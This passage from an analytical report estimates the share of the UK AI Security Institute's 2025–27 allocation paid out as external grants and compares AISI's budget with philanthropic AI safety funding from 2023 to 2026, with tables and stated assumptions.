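The danger is probably smaller for the Alignment Project than for a rating agency, since most of the projects AISI has described develop methods or theories and do not judge a particular company's product. AISI itself is more exposed because it tests OpenAI's and Anthropic's models, depends on the companies for access before release, and would probably want them to contribute again if it opened another round. Public funding for its core budget gives it some protection, but if companies contributed a larger share of the next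 round, AISI would find a critical test result more awkward to publish.

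## Calculating the share of spending granted out

Grants to outside researchers will probably make up about 9 per cent of the £126 million that DSIT allocated to AISI for 2025–26 and 2026–27, with a plausible range of 4 to 17 per cent. The rest stays in-house, apart from anything AISI leaves unspent. Part of the estimate is a forecast because 2026–27 does not end until March 2027.

### The counting rule

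The grant share is what AISI pays out in grants over a period, divided by its allocation for that period. The allocation is the best available denominator because DSIT has never published what AISI actually spent.

Only grants count towards the share, not contracts. The government's *Grants Statistics Bulletin 2024 to 2025* (2026) separates the two in the same way.

The share granted out also excludes in-kind support. The time that AISI's staff give to Alignment Project teams is already in-house spending, and counting it as grants would make little difference. One day a month for a year on each of 60 projects would take AISI's researchers 720 days. At £160,000 a year for each researcher, the central figure in the payroll estimate, those days would cost about £0.5 million, or 0.4 per cent of the two years' allocation.

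Partners' contributions to the Alignment Project also come out, and each grant belongs to the year in which AISI pays it.

### From 25 per cent to 9 per cent

The quickest calculation is to add the £27 million Alignment Project to the £5 million Challenge Fund and divide by the allocation, which gives 25 per cent. Applying the rule lowers this share in stages.

| Step | Grants | Share of £126m |
|---|---|---|
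| Alignment Project and Challenge Fund, as announced | £32.0m | 25% |
| Take out OpenAI's £5.6m | £26.4m | 21% |
| Add the Systemic AI Safety Grants | £29.9m | 24% |
| Take out the other partners' money | £17.0m | 13% |
| Count half of the Challenge Fund as awarded | £14.5m | 12% |
| Leave out payments due after March 2027 | £11.7m | 9% |

OpenAI's contribution is the easiest to remove because the UK AI Security Institute published the amount. Adding the systemic grants then raises the total by £3.5 million, the midpoint of their probable cost.

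The largest correction, and one of the least certain, is for the other partners' contributions. The table uses £8.5 million for AISI's own contribution to the Alignment Project, the midpoint of the probable range of £5 million to £12 million. On that estimate, the other partners would account for £12.9 million of the £21.4 million left after OpenAI's share.

For the Challenge Fund, half is simply a guess between nothing and the whole £5 million.

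AISI announced the first Alignment Project awards only in February 2026 and pays in arrears, so it can have paid very little by the end of March. Projects can last from four months to two years. If AISI pays out its £8.5 million evenly over 18 months from April 2026, two-thirds of it, or £5.7 million, falls in 2026–27.

Using the announced amounts for all three programmes would greatly overstate the share granted out. They total £40.5 million, including the full £8.5 million for the systemic grants reported in Computer Weekly's *UK government unveils AI safety research funding details*. That is 32 per cent of the allocation, more than three times the central estimate.

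### Low, central and high estimates

The low estimate assumes that AISI awarded nothing from the Challenge Fund, put only £5 million into the Alignment Project and is paying that out over two years. It also assumes that the systemic grants cost £3 million and started on time in February 2025, so 15 per cent of the work fell in 2024–25. The high estimate assumes that AISI awarded as much as it could and pays it all by March 2027.

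| Grants paid in 2025–26 and 2026–27 | Low | Central | High |
|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic grants | £2.6m | £3.5m | £4.0m |
| Challenge Fund | £0 | £2.5m | £5.0m |
| Alignment Project, AISI's own money | £2.5m | £5.7m | £12.0m |
| Total | £5.1m | £11.7m | £21.0m |
| Grant share | 4% | 9% | 17% |
| In-house share, including any underspend | 96% | 91% | 83% |
| Assumption that moves it most | No Challenge Fund awards | Half of the Challenge Fund awarded | £12m from AISI for the Alignment Project |

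The low estimate depends most on the Challenge Fund, and would double to 8 per cent if AISI had awarded and paid the full £5 million. The central estimate could be anywhere between 7 and 11 per cent depending on the fund, and the size of AISI's contribution to the Alignment Project matters almost as much. The high estimate depends most on that contribution, and falls from 17 to 11 per cent if AISI contributed £5 million instead of £12 million.

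AISI has described two payment schedules for Challenge Fund recipients. According to its *Grants* page in spring 2025, it would pay monthly in arrears once recipients had reported on their milestones. According to its other guidance, it would pay at the end of a project. The central estimate assumes monthly payment, so almost all spending on a one-year project that started on 1 April 2026, the date Contracts Finder lists, falls in 2026–27. If AISI pays at the end, the £2.5 million moves into 2027–28 and the central estimate of the share drops to 7 per cent.

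Changing the divisor has less effect. If AISI spends 90 per cent of its allocation, the central estimate is 10 per cent of actual spending. If the Treasury spreads its additional £120 million over four years, AISI has £156 million for the two years and the share is 7 per cent. None of these changes moves the central estimate outside the range in the table.

### If contracts count as external

A measure of all AISI money that reaches outside organisations would include contracts as well as grants. Either can pay the same researcher's salary, though AISI sets the questions under a contract.

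A notice on Contracts Finder (2025) covers research and development consultancy for AISI from 21 October 2024 to 31 March 2025, worth up to £5.3 million. AISI paid at most £0.6 million in systemic grants in 2024–25, so including this contract at its full value would raise that year's external share from under 1 per cent to as much as 9 per cent.

At its ceiling, the contract would have cost about £1 million a month. That is almost as much as AISI's average monthly total for large supplier payments in the two months of DSIT's lists that the spending estimate uses. Either AISI used much less than the ceiling or the estimate of £13 million a year for suppliers is too low. The contract may also overlap with the £5 million contract that Rethink Priorities appears to hold, so adding the two could count some work twice.

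The next table applies two wider definitions to the central estimate. The narrower one includes evaluation contracts at an assumed £5.3 million a year, which is what AISI may have spent on them in 2024–25. The broader one includes all large payments to suppliers.

| What counts as external | Two-year total | Share of £126m |
|---|---|---|
| Grants only | £11.7m | 9% |
| Grants and evaluation contracts | £22.3m | 18% |
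| Grants and all large supplier payments | £37.7m | 30% |

Including contracts therefore doubles or triples the share, a bigger effect than any of the doubts about the grants themselves. Even on the broadest definition, about 70 per cent of the allocation stays with AISI for staff, computing and other costs, or goes unspent. The 30 per cent figure, which includes contracts, is less reliable than the 9 per cent for grants alone because the supplier estimate is rough. The grants-only figure is the right one to compare with other funders' grant lists.

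### Official figures

The government does not seem to have published the split between AISI's in-house spending and its grants in parliamentary answers, in freedom of information replies or on AISI's pages. The closest it has come is Kanishka Narayan's December 2025 answer about the Alignment Project, in which he did not say how much of the £15 million was AISI's.

The department's financial documents do not show the share granted out either. DSIT's *Supplementary Estimate 2025-26* puts spending on AI under the same heading as broadband, the communications regulator Ofcom and the Information Commissioner's Office. If the £238.3 million capital budget under that heading included all of AISI's £66 million, AISI accounted for more than a quarter of it, but DSIT did not separate grants from other spending. In its 2025–26 accounts, DSIT described the £240 million for the next four years as money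 to give government a scientific understanding of AI risks, and did not mention grants.

The central estimate implies that AISI has committed £14.5 million of its own money, which is close to the "over £15 million" for grants on its website. This is only mild support for the estimate, because the website's figure may include other backers' money.

The government grants register, in which departments list their grants by scheme and individual award, could provide a better test. The 2024–25 edition came out in March 2026 and covers a year in which AISI had hardly begun to pay grants. If the government keeps to the same timetable, the 2025–26 register will appear around March 2027, and the one with most of the Alignment Project payments will appear a year later.

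Even then, a search for AISI could miss some of the money. UKRI paid the systemic grants, so they are probably included in one of its own schemes, such as Innovate UK's, worth £1.2 billion in 2024–25, or the Engineering and Physical Sciences Research Council's, worth £881 million. According to the *Grants Statistics Bulletin 2024 to 2025*, departments can also record a cost either when they pay it (cash basis) or when the work takes place (accruals basis). Some entries leave out details for national security reasons, which could easily apply to an institute that studies weapons and hacking.

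The quickest way to settle this would be to ask, in a parliamentary question, how much AISI itself has paid in grants each year, with partners' contributions shown separately.

### How the share has moved since 2023

The grant share was zero or very close to zero in AISI's first year. AISI called the systemic grants "the first grant scheme" it had delivered, and the winners could not have started work before February 2025.

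| Financial year | Allocation | Grants paid, central estimate | Grant share | Range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023–24 | £35.5m | £0 | 0% | – |
| 2024–25 | about £64.5m | £0 | 0% | Under 1% |
| 2025–26 | £66m | £3.5m | 5% | 4–6% |
| 2026–27 | £60m | £8.2m | 14% | 4–28% |
| Four years | £226m | £11.7m | 5% | 2–9% |

The estimate for 2025–26 has a narrow range because almost all of that year's grants were systemic grants, which AISI capped at £200,000 each. The range for 2026–27 is much wider because it depends on the two programmes whose sums AISI has not published. The share almost certainly rose between 2023 and 2026, but in 2026–27 it could have stayed at about 4 per cent or jumped above 25 per cent.

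Part of the rise in 2026–27 comes from the smaller allocation. If AISI had kept its £66 million, the central share would be 12 per cent instead of 14.

The share will probably fall again in 2027–28 unless AISI opens a new programme. On the central assumptions, only £2.8 million of its Alignment Project money will be left to pay after March 2027. That would be 5 per cent of a £60 million allocation, or 3 per cent if the Treasury's new money raises the allocation to £100 million. AISI has said it expects to run further academic grant programmes. To keep the share at 14 per cent of a £100 million allocation, it would have to pay out £14 million in grants that year, more than the central estimate for the previous four years combined.

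## Philanthropic grant records, 2023 to 2026

Philanthropic funders gave roughly $570 million to AI safety in 2025 and expect to give about $1.85 billion in 2026. Both totals are rough sums of the figures for each funder in the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026) from Manifund, an online platform for small grants, last updated on 1 November. About 70 per cent of the 2025 money came from Coefficient Giving, whose total for that year could be anywhere from $157 million to $409 million, depending on which grants count as AI safety.

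Most funders report in dollars. At the exchange rate of early 2026, $100 million was about £75 million.

### Seven funders, year by year

| Funder | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | None found | $168m | $351m | Over $1bn expected |
| Longview Philanthropy | None found | About $30m or less | Over $60m | $200m target |
| Survival and Flourishing Fund (all causes) | $33m | $41m | $35m | $64m |
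| AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund | About $7m for 2023 and 2024 together | See 2023 | About $15m | $25m to $40m |
| Schmidt Sciences | None found | None found | $10m | About $20m (a guess) |
| Future of Life Institute | None found | None found | $7.1m | None found |
| Long-Term Future Fund | $5m to $6m | $5m to $6m | $1.2m | $1.5m |

The Coefficient Giving row uses the funder's own totals for "technical AI safety, security, and fieldbuilding", from *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026). These are commitments, which grantees may receive over several years. In August 2026 it committed $352 million, slightly more than in all of 2025. The only figure for 2023 covers all its causes, including malaria and farm animals. *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024* (Berger, 2024) put annual giving at more than $750 million. In March 2026 Alexander Berger, the chief executive,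 wrote that AI giving might not "increase dramatically" that year, but by September it was on course to triple.

Longview Philanthropy mainly advises rich donors on where to give. It directed over $60 million to AI safety in 2025, more than twice its 2024 figure, so the table lists about $30 million or less for 2024. A later job advert listed over $75 million for 2025, but that figure covers all of Longview's causes. The $200 million for 2026 was a goal in hiring materials that Longview has since taken down.

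The Survival and Flourishing Fund's published rounds add up to more than the yearly total on its home page for 2023 and less for 2024. *SFF Grant & Application Announcements* lists two rounds for 2023 worth $42.3 million together, but that includes $9.6 million from a separate programme, Lightspeed Grants, which the fund added at Jaan Tallinn's request. The remaining $32.7 million matches the $33 million on the home page. For 2024, the two rounds total only $24 million, while the home page lists $41 million. The fund also began making grants that year through a committee that acts without applications, which may account for some of the $17 million difference.

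Dustin Moskovitz, Coefficient Giving's main donor, joined Tallinn in funding the 2026 round and is paying $29 million of it. The fund has reduced the round from $64.6 million to $63.1 million, and it withdrew one recommendation in October after objecting to the recipient's public statements.

JueYan Zhang, a former BlackRock manager, founded the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund in 2023 to make fast grants. The fund publishes no yearly accounts, so the sums in the table come from Manifund's estimates. Manifund puts the fund's total giving at $47 million, with $15 million in 2025 and $25 million in 2026, which leaves about $7 million for 2023 and 2024. Manifund also gives a figure of $40 million for 2026, based on private conversations. The fund says it has raised "more than $30 million", so either that figure is out of date or the estimates are too high.

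Schmidt Sciences, the science foundation of former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and his wife, Wendy, announced $10 million for 27 projects in February 2025. It made 21 more awards in early 2026 without giving their value, and by November it had not named the winners of three further competitions. The Future of Life Institute, a campaigning charity, published its 2025 grant list in July 2026. The eight grants include $2.3 million to the Center for AI Risk Management & Alignment and $1 million to the media company HITRECORD.

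The Long-Term Future Fund made small grants, often to individual researchers. It once made 100 to 200 a year, but made 20 in 2025. Its managers closed it in August 2026, partly because of friction over grants to individuals and companies, and a new Transformative AI Fund replaced it. The Long-Term Future Fund's public database lists $0.69 million in grants for 2026, while a payout chart shows $1.52 million. Over the fund's lifetime, the database is missing about 123 grants worth $4.9 million.

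### How a grant enters Coefficient Giving's database

Coefficient Giving's staff usually find projects through their own research, though they also invite applications on set topics. A staff member investigates the project and recommends a sum. Since 2026, a typical grant has needed approval from only one other person. Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, has paid for most of the grants. Coefficient Giving then publishes an entry with the recipient, amount, award date and focus area.

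Open Philanthropy's *SeedAI — General Support* (2025), published under the funder's old name, is a typical entry. It records a grant of $1,610,178 to SeedAI in March 2025, partly for work on policy approaches to testing AI. The grant is listed under the focus area "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", so the database counts policy work as AI safety, alongside technical research.

Open Philanthropy's database often lists grants for AI safety training outside its AI category. The Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator teaches engineers the skills for technical alignment work, but its grant of about $1 million comes under "Global Catastrophic Risks Capacity Building", according to Longterm Wiki's *Alignment Research Engineer Accelerator — AI Safety Technical Program (2025)*, which copies the database's entries. Open Philanthropy's *Cambridge AI Safety Hub — Operating Costs* lists a grant to a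 group of students and professionals in Cambridge under the same category, which also includes $62,000 for courses on existential risk at MIT. Searching only the AI category therefore misses some alignment training, while adding the whole capacity-building category brings in work on other risks.

The database records a multi-year grant once, at full value. FAR.AI, a research non-profit, received $28,675,000 over three years, and Longterm Wiki's *FAR.AI — AI Safety Research and Field-building* dates the whole sum to September 2025. Longterm Wiki's *Institute for AI Policy and Strategy — General Support (2025)* records another $11,510,081 over two years. If both recipients spend evenly, only $15.3 million of the $40.2 million belongs to the first year. Spreading just these two grants over their terms would lower the 2025 total for Coefficient Giving's main AI fund by almost 8 per cent and raise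 the totals for later years.

The entries also change after publication. The total for 2025 in one of the two relevant funds fell from $97 million to $85 million in the second half of September 2026, presumably because staff moved grants to other dates or categories. Any figure from the database therefore needs an access date.

The most serious gap is in the newest and largest grants. The main AI fund's public list had 75 grants worth $240.6 million for 2026 when Manifund checked it in the autumn. It did not include three grants that together are worth about as much as the whole list: $160 million for Resolution, Geoffrey Irving's new alignment organisation; more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control untrustworthy AI systems; and $10 million for an institute that the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman is setting up.

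### One funder, five totals

Published figures for Coefficient Giving's AI safety grants in 2024 run from $12 million to $168 million, and all of them may be right.

| What counts | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Technical alignment and oversight | About $12m | – |
| All technical AI safety | $46m | $157m |
| Technical safety, security and field-building | $168m | $351m |
| Main AI fund in the database | – | $324m |
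| Main AI fund and the fund for other catastrophic risks | – | $409m |

The $12 million figure comes from Transformer, not from the funder. Transformer's July 2025 article on the launch of the Alignment Project gives the sum for "last year" (2024) but doesn't itemise the grants.

Berger's *Our Progress in 2024 and Plans for 2025* (2025) explains most of the difference between that sum and the next row. It put 2024 spending on technical AI safety research at "roughly $50 million", which a later letter refined to $46 million. About $25 million of that paid for better tests of what AI agents can do, including whether they could help with cyber attacks. Adding Transformer's $12 million makes $37 million, which leaves around $10 million for other technical work, such as research on the inner workings of models. The $12 million is therefore a plausible figure for alignment and oversight in 2024,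 but far too low for the funder's AI safety giving as a whole. It also soon went out of date. Berger thought the 2024 rate had been "too slow", and Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that technical giving more than tripled in 2025, to $157 million across more than 200 grants.

That count of more than 200 technical grants exceeds the 189 grants, including policy work, that the database lists under the main AI fund for 2025. Some technical grants must be listed elsewhere or not at all.

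It is also unclear whether the $351 million includes policy grants, because the funder's label lists only technical safety, security and field-building. If the figure excludes policy grants such as the one to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, the true total for 2025 is higher.

There is a strong case for counting field-building grants, because they helped train many of the researchers. In 2019 the funder gave $250,000 to a summer programme, run by a few people at Stanford, that became MATS, a training scheme for AI safety researchers. MATS now takes about 100 people at a time and reports that over 80 per cent of its former participants work full-time in AI safety. Counting policy grants is more contentious, since some of the groups campaign for particular laws. These grants belong in a total of what donors give to the whole cause, but not in a total of what donors spend on research.

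### Recounting one year from the individual grants

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 round is the best one to check by adding up the grants, because its *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) lists every grant with its amount. The 88 listed grants add up to $34.3 million, the same as the fund's stated total. Twelve evaluators estimated how useful more money would be to each applicant, Tallinn decided how much to trust each evaluator, and software used these judgments to propose grant amounts, which Tallinn could adjust.

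| Step | Total |
|---|---|
| All 88 grants | $34.3m |
| Take out biosecurity and other causes | $29.4m |
| Take out pledges that depend on other donors | About $20m |

The middle figure comes from *SFF 2025 funding by cause area* (2025), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum that assigned each organisation to one or two causes based on its website. Counting only the organisations that clearly work on AI gave $28.2 million, and counting every organisation that does some AI work gave $30.6 million. The best guess is the average of the two. The post starts from a total $103,000 lower than the fund's, which is exactly the size of the grant to Forethought Research, so the post may have left that grant out.

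The biggest grants outside AI, totaling $2.25 million, went to SecureDNA and SecureBio for biosecurity. Another $667,000 went to Ovelle Bio, a fertility company.

In 2025 the Survival and Flourishing Fund began to offer some of its money as matching pledges, which Jaan Tallinn pays only if other people donate to the same organisation. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, for example, received a recommendation for $1.6 million, of which $1.4 million was a pledge. Pledges made up $9.7 million of the $34 million round the fund announced, almost all of it for AI organisations. If the recipients found no matching donors, AI safety would get about $20 million from the round. Most of them probably did find donors, given how fast the field's funding was growing, but the fund's list of grants doesn't show whether they did.

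The ten largest grants took $13 million, 38 per cent of the round. Only three of them, worth $3.1 million in total, went to organisations whose main work is technical research (FAR.AI, Palisade Research and PIBBSS). The other seven recipients include the AI Policy Institute, which commissions opinion polls, the AI Futures Project, which writes forecasts, and the Tarbell Center, which trains journalists. The round is therefore much smaller than its published size if only technical safety research, strictly defined, is counted.

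### The new donors of 2026

Several funders that gave little or nothing to AI safety before 2025 now plan to give tens or hundreds of millions of dollars. Those that depend on an AI company's money belong in a separate category, because the company has an interest in what the research finds.

| Donor | Class | Sum |
|---|---|---|
| Macroscopic | Private | Up to $100m in 2026, for all its causes |
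| Astralis Foundation | Private | About $100m planned for 2026 |
| Lightcone Commons | Private | About $45m in its first round |
| GTR AI Safety Fund | Private | €50m over three to seven years |
| OpenAI Foundation | Company-linked | Over $130m in preparation in June 2026 |
| Nvidia | Company | Computing valued at $250m over five years |
| Mercor | Company | $5m |

Macroscopic, a Swiss non-profit, has existed since 2019 but gave only about $30 million in 2025. Its $100 million also has to cover animal welfare and work on democracy. The Astralis Foundation pools money from more than a dozen donors, concentrates on Europe and Asia, and had raised over $60 million for 2026 by August. Astralis Foundation's *Middle Powers and Transformative AI* (2026) describes a call for proposals worth around $10 million that the two funders share, so that sum could appear in both their records.

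Lightcone Commons is a marketplace where several donors use the same evaluators. Its backers include Tallinn and Moskovitz. The Long-Term Future Fund also put in about $2 million of its remaining money before closing. Adding Lightcone's $45 million to those donors' own totals would count some of the money twice.

The OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI, said in June 2026 that it was finalising more than $130 million in grants for "AI resilience". This includes model safety, protection against biological and cyber attacks, and the effects of AI on young people. Manifund expects $250 million for the year. The foundation had still not published a list of these grants by 1 November, so outsiders cannot tell how much is for AI safety as other funders define it.

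Nvidia's gift is for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. It is in-kind support, valued by Nvidia itself, which makes the chips, and Manifund leaves it out of its main table. Smaller in-kind offers are common. For example, the AI company Thinking Machines offers researchers up to $50,000 each in credits for its own training service (*Announcing Safety Research Grants*, 2026).

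The AI Safety Fund combines industry and philanthropic money. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, set it up in late 2023 with over $10 million. The Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI as backers, along with the philanthropic funders Schmidt Sciences and Jaan Tallinn.

The private donors are not wholly independent of the AI industry either. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspects that Tallinn and Moskovitz are "pretty leveraged into AI", so a crash in AI company valuations could shrink private and company-linked giving together. Astralis takes no money from major AI companies or their employees. Coefficient Giving invests in AI safety and biosecurity companies as well as making grants, but it has promised the shares to the Against Malaria Foundation so that it gains nothing if its policy work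 helps those companies.

### Estimates for the whole field

Manifund publishes the two most complete counts, the bulletin and a database called Trace. By November 2026, Trace covered $3.5 billion of AI safety funding, in more than 4,900 grants from over 800 funders since 2007. That total includes rough estimates for funders that publish nothing, and it can't be compared with one year's giving because it spans almost 20 years.

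The bulletin's figures for 2025 add up to about $570 million, including the Future of Life Institute and $409 million from Coefficient Giving's two funds. Using Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million lowers the total to about $515 million. Counting only its $157 million for technical safety lowers the total to about $320 million, though that still includes every other funder's policy and field-building grants. The estimate therefore varies by up to $250 million depending on which definition is used for this one funder.

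In 2024, Coefficient Giving, the Survival and Flourishing Fund, Longview and the Long-Term Future Fund together gave at most about $245 million. Tactical Opportunities would add a few million. In 2025, all five gave about $460 million, an increase of more than 80%. The 2025 total uses Coefficient Giving's own figure of $351 million for its giving.

The forecast of $1.85 billion for 2026 is much less certain, because it mixes targets, announcements and grants already made. An earlier version of the bulletin on the Effective Altruism Forum, the *AI Safety Funder Bulletin* (2026), forecast $354 million for Longview by doubling the $177 million increase in the total on Longview's website in the first half of the year. Manifund now uses Longview's own target of $200 million. Forecasts can also be too low. The Survival and Flourishing Fund expected to distribute $20 million to $40 million in 2026,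 but its main round alone came to $63 million.

Manifund warns that some money appears in two rows. For example, Coefficient Giving gave $25.6 million over three years to BlueDot Impact, a training organisation that now makes its own grants. Manifund expects BlueDot to give $11 million in 2026, so the overlap is small compared with the total.

Other published figures concern money that donors haven't given yet. Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*, reports the writer Nan Ransohoff's estimate that the stock market listings of Anthropic and OpenAI would create $370 billion in new philanthropic assets. If donors spent 10 per cent a year, they would give $37 billion annually across all causes. Chuzeville (2026), in *AI safety philanthropic capital*, starts from the same assets and asks how much could reach AI safety once donors have sold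 their shares, decided how fast to give and chosen their causes. These are scenarios, and Berger told Smith that his organisation has "basically no idea" what the future will bring. Anthropic's shares were trading by late November 2026, but any effect on grants will take time to appear.

### Giving that leaves no public record

The largest known gap in Coefficient Giving's records is money from donors other than Good Ventures. Berger wrote in 2025 that the grants database generally leaves out gifts the organisation advises these donors on, because it didn't want to take "undue credit". Across all causes, they supplied about 15 per cent of the money it raised or directed in 2024 and over $200 million in 2025. Coefficient Giving has not published how much of that went to AI safety.

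Coefficient Giving's company investments are also missing from the grant lists. The Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026) announced the pledge of shares from these investments, which Manifund reports could reach hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027. The investments may fund much the same safety work as grants.

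Longview doesn't publish a list of the gifts its clients make directly to the organisations it recommends. For its Frontier AI Fund, it has published only the number of organisations supported in the first nine months, which was 18. The Tactical Opportunities fund discloses only slightly more. Its Manifund account shows 17 grants worth $1.75 million in 2025, about 12 per cent of its estimated giving that year. The fund and Schmidt Sciences also contribute to the Alignment Project, but neither sum is public.

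A recipient's announcement can sometimes fill a gap in the grant records. *FAR.AI Secures Over $30 Million in Multi-Funder Support* (2026) names Coefficient Giving, Schmidt Sciences and the Survival and Flourishing Fund among FAR.AI's backers for 2025. The published grants from Coefficient Giving and the Survival and Flourishing Fund total $29.6 million, which is nearly all of the "over $30 million", though the exact total might be somewhat higher.

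Gifts from individuals are the hardest to trace. American private foundations have to list their grants in public tax returns, usually many months after the year ends, but individuals who give directly to charities don't have to disclose their gifts. Many wealthy donors use donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity that makes grants on their advice and doesn't have to name them. Lightcone's launch announcement mentioned two anonymous donors offering a combined total of at least $5 million, but its website no longer mentions them. If employees of the AI companies give away their new wealth in the same ways, a growing share of AI safety funding will never appear in any funder's database.

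## Public and philanthropic sums compared

AISI's budget equalled about 29 per cent of philanthropic AI safety grants in 2024 and about 4 per cent in 2026. The budget hardly changed between those years, while donors' commitments grew about sevenfold. AISI's grants to outside researchers have never exceeded about 1 per cent of what donors give. Public funding is highest relative to philanthropic funding in alignment research, where AISI's own money in the Alignment Project equalled about a quarter of Coefficient Giving's alignment grants for 2025.

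### Matching the currencies and the years

The table below uses a rate of $1.27 to the pound for 2023 and 2024, and $1.34 for 2025 and 2026. Both rates come from conversions published at the time. *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a LessWrong post by McAleese, put £1.5 billion at about $1.9 billion. Hürriyet Daily News' *UK pledges more funding to guard against AI risks* converted AISI's extra £120 million into $161 million in October 2026. Using $1.34 for all four years would change the 2023 and 2024 figures by about 5 per cent, which is small beside the other uncertainties.

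Donors mostly report by calendar year, but AISI's allocations run from April to March, so each calendar year in the table combines a quarter of one allocation with three-quarters of the next. The 2025 figure is a quarter of the £64.5 million for 2024–25 (£16.1 million) plus three-quarters of the £66 million for 2025–26 (£49.5 million), or £65.6 million. This assumes that AISI spends evenly through the year, though it was hiring quickly and probably spent more towards the end. The 2023 figure covers only nine months, because the Taskforce had no budget before that April.

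| | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AISI's budget | £27m ($34m) | £57m ($73m) | £66m ($88m) | £62m ($82m) |
| New grants from AISI's own money | £0 | £0 | £3.5m ($4.7m) | £11m ($15m) |
| All philanthropic grants | £63m–£122m ($80m–$155m) | £197m ($250m) | £384m ($515m) | £1,381m ($1,850m) |
| Coefficient Giving's part of these | £36m–£95m ($46m–$121m) | £132m ($168m) | £262m ($351m) | £746m ($1,000m) |
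| AISI's budget as a share of all philanthropic grants | 22–42% | 29% | 17% | 4% |

The 2026 philanthropic figures are forecasts, and the figures for AISI's grants are central estimates. The budget row leaves out the extra £120 million, which will probably not start to arrive until April 2027.

Coefficient Giving has not published a figure for its 2023 AI grants, so the table uses McAleese's count of $46 million from the funder's database. He put the Survival and Flourishing Fund at about $30 million and the Long-Term Future Fund at $4.3 million, for a total of $80 million across the three. But he counts only research on the most serious risks from advanced AI. For 2024 he found $63.6 million from Coefficient Giving, while the funder's own, broader total was $168 million, or 2.6 times as much. Multiplying his 2023 figure by 2.6 gives the upper end of the range.

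The definition matters just as much for 2024. McAleese's total for that year was $111 million, including $10 million from the US National Science Foundation and $9.9 million from OpenAI. Without those two, donors gave $91 million, and AISI's budget was equal to 80 per cent of that. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) implies a much larger total. It estimates that donors gave $9 billion to $15 billion to climate work in 2023, about 20 times what they gave to AI safety and security in 2024. That would put AI funding at $450 million to $750 million. The figure is higher than McAleese's at least in part because Coefficient Giving knows of private gifts that no database lists. AISI's budget would be 10 to 16 per cent of this larger total.

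The 2024 share could therefore be almost anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. The fall since then is much more certain, because the table uses roughly the same definition for 2024, 2025 and 2026.

### Who puts more money into the field?

Philanthropic grants together exceeded AISI's whole budget in every year, but AISI was still one of the largest single funders. In 2024 and 2025 only Coefficient Giving had more to spend on AI safety. In 2026 AISI ranks about sixth, behind the OpenAI Foundation and Longview Philanthropy, as well as Macroscopic and the Astralis Foundation, which each plan to give up to about $100 million.

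The extra £120 million will not restore AISI's position relative to philanthropic donors. AISI would have about £90 million in calendar 2027 whether the Treasury spreads the money over three years or four, equal to 6.5 per cent of what donors expect to give in 2026. Even if AISI had received the whole £120 million in 2026, its budget that year would have been 13 per cent of philanthropic grants.

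Part of the gap arises because donors record multi-year grants at full value. In 2026, for instance, Coefficient Giving recommended $68 million for Epoch AI over three years. If the average grant lasts two years and half of each year's commitments are paid the following year, AISI's budget would be 7 per cent of the money donors paid out in 2026, and 23 per cent in 2025. However, AISI probably did not spend its full allocation for 2024–25, which would lower its share. If it left £20 million unspent, its share for 2024 falls from 29 to 21 per cent.

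Comparing budgets leaves out the access AISI has as a government body. AI companies let it test their models before release, partly because it belongs to a government, and it can share what it learns with ministers and security agencies. A charity with ten times the budget might not get the same access. Donors have paid for some of the testing tools, though. Coefficient Giving supported Cybench, a set of hacking tests, and LAB-Bench, which covers biology, and evaluators use both to check models before release.

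Leaving out testing would also make AISI's share smaller. If testing takes up half the budget, the other half is about 2 per cent of philanthropic giving in 2026. The objection is a good reason not to treat a share of the money as a share of the influence, but philanthropists still spend more than AISI.

The comparison also counts only one public body against many donors, although other governments and agencies fund AI safety too. The National Science Foundation's programme was worth $10 million a year in 2023 and 2024, and ARIA announced £59 million for Safeguarded AI. If ARIA spends that money evenly over four years, AISI, the NSF and ARIA together had about £80 million in 2024, or 41 per cent of philanthropic giving. In 2026, adding ARIA to AISI raises the public share only from 4 to between 5 and 6 per cent. A complete count of public money would be higher, but it would need well over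 £1 billion that is not in the table to match the donors in 2026.

Comparing AISI with the largest donor alone avoids this problem. AISI's budget was 43 per cent of Coefficient Giving's AI safety commitments in 2024, 25 per cent in 2025 and 8 per cent in 2026.

The table leaves out what AI companies spend on their own safety teams. McAleese estimated that these teams cost four companies about $32 million in 2023, roughly as much as the Taskforce's budget for that year. The companies are much larger now, so they probably spend far more.

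### Where can an outside researcher apply?

People at universities and small non-profits cannot apply for AISI's salaries or computing budget, so the relevant comparison for them is between AISI's grants and the donors' grants. With each grant counted at full value in the year of its award, AISI's grants were 0.9 per cent of the philanthropic total in 2025 and 0.8 per cent in 2026. The 2026 share would be only 1.2 per cent even if AISI awarded the whole Challenge Fund and put £12 million of its own money into the Alignment Project.

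This understates how useful AISI is to applicants, because donors choose most of their grants without an open competition. Manifund lists six funders that accept general applications, and together they expect to give about $142 million (£106 million) in 2026. Most of that comes from the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Lightcone Commons, which share some donors. AISI's £11 million is about a tenth of the money open to applications. The true share is lower, because Coefficient Giving also takes applications on certain topics.

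Grant sizes also differ. According to McAleese, the median AI safety grant was $25,000 at the Long-Term Future Fund, $100,000 at the Survival and Flourishing Fund and $257,000 at Coefficient Giving. AISI's grants start at £50,000, so they suit an established research group better than one person who wants a few months' salary.

AISI also takes longer to award grants. BlueDot Impact takes five days on average to decide on grants of up to $20,000, while AISI took almost seven months from launching the Alignment Project to naming the winners. AISI's acceptance rate is not obviously lower, though. It funded about one in 13 applications to that programme, while grantmaking.ai, a small philanthropic scheme that closed its first round in July 2026, funded 33 of 581, or about one in 18.

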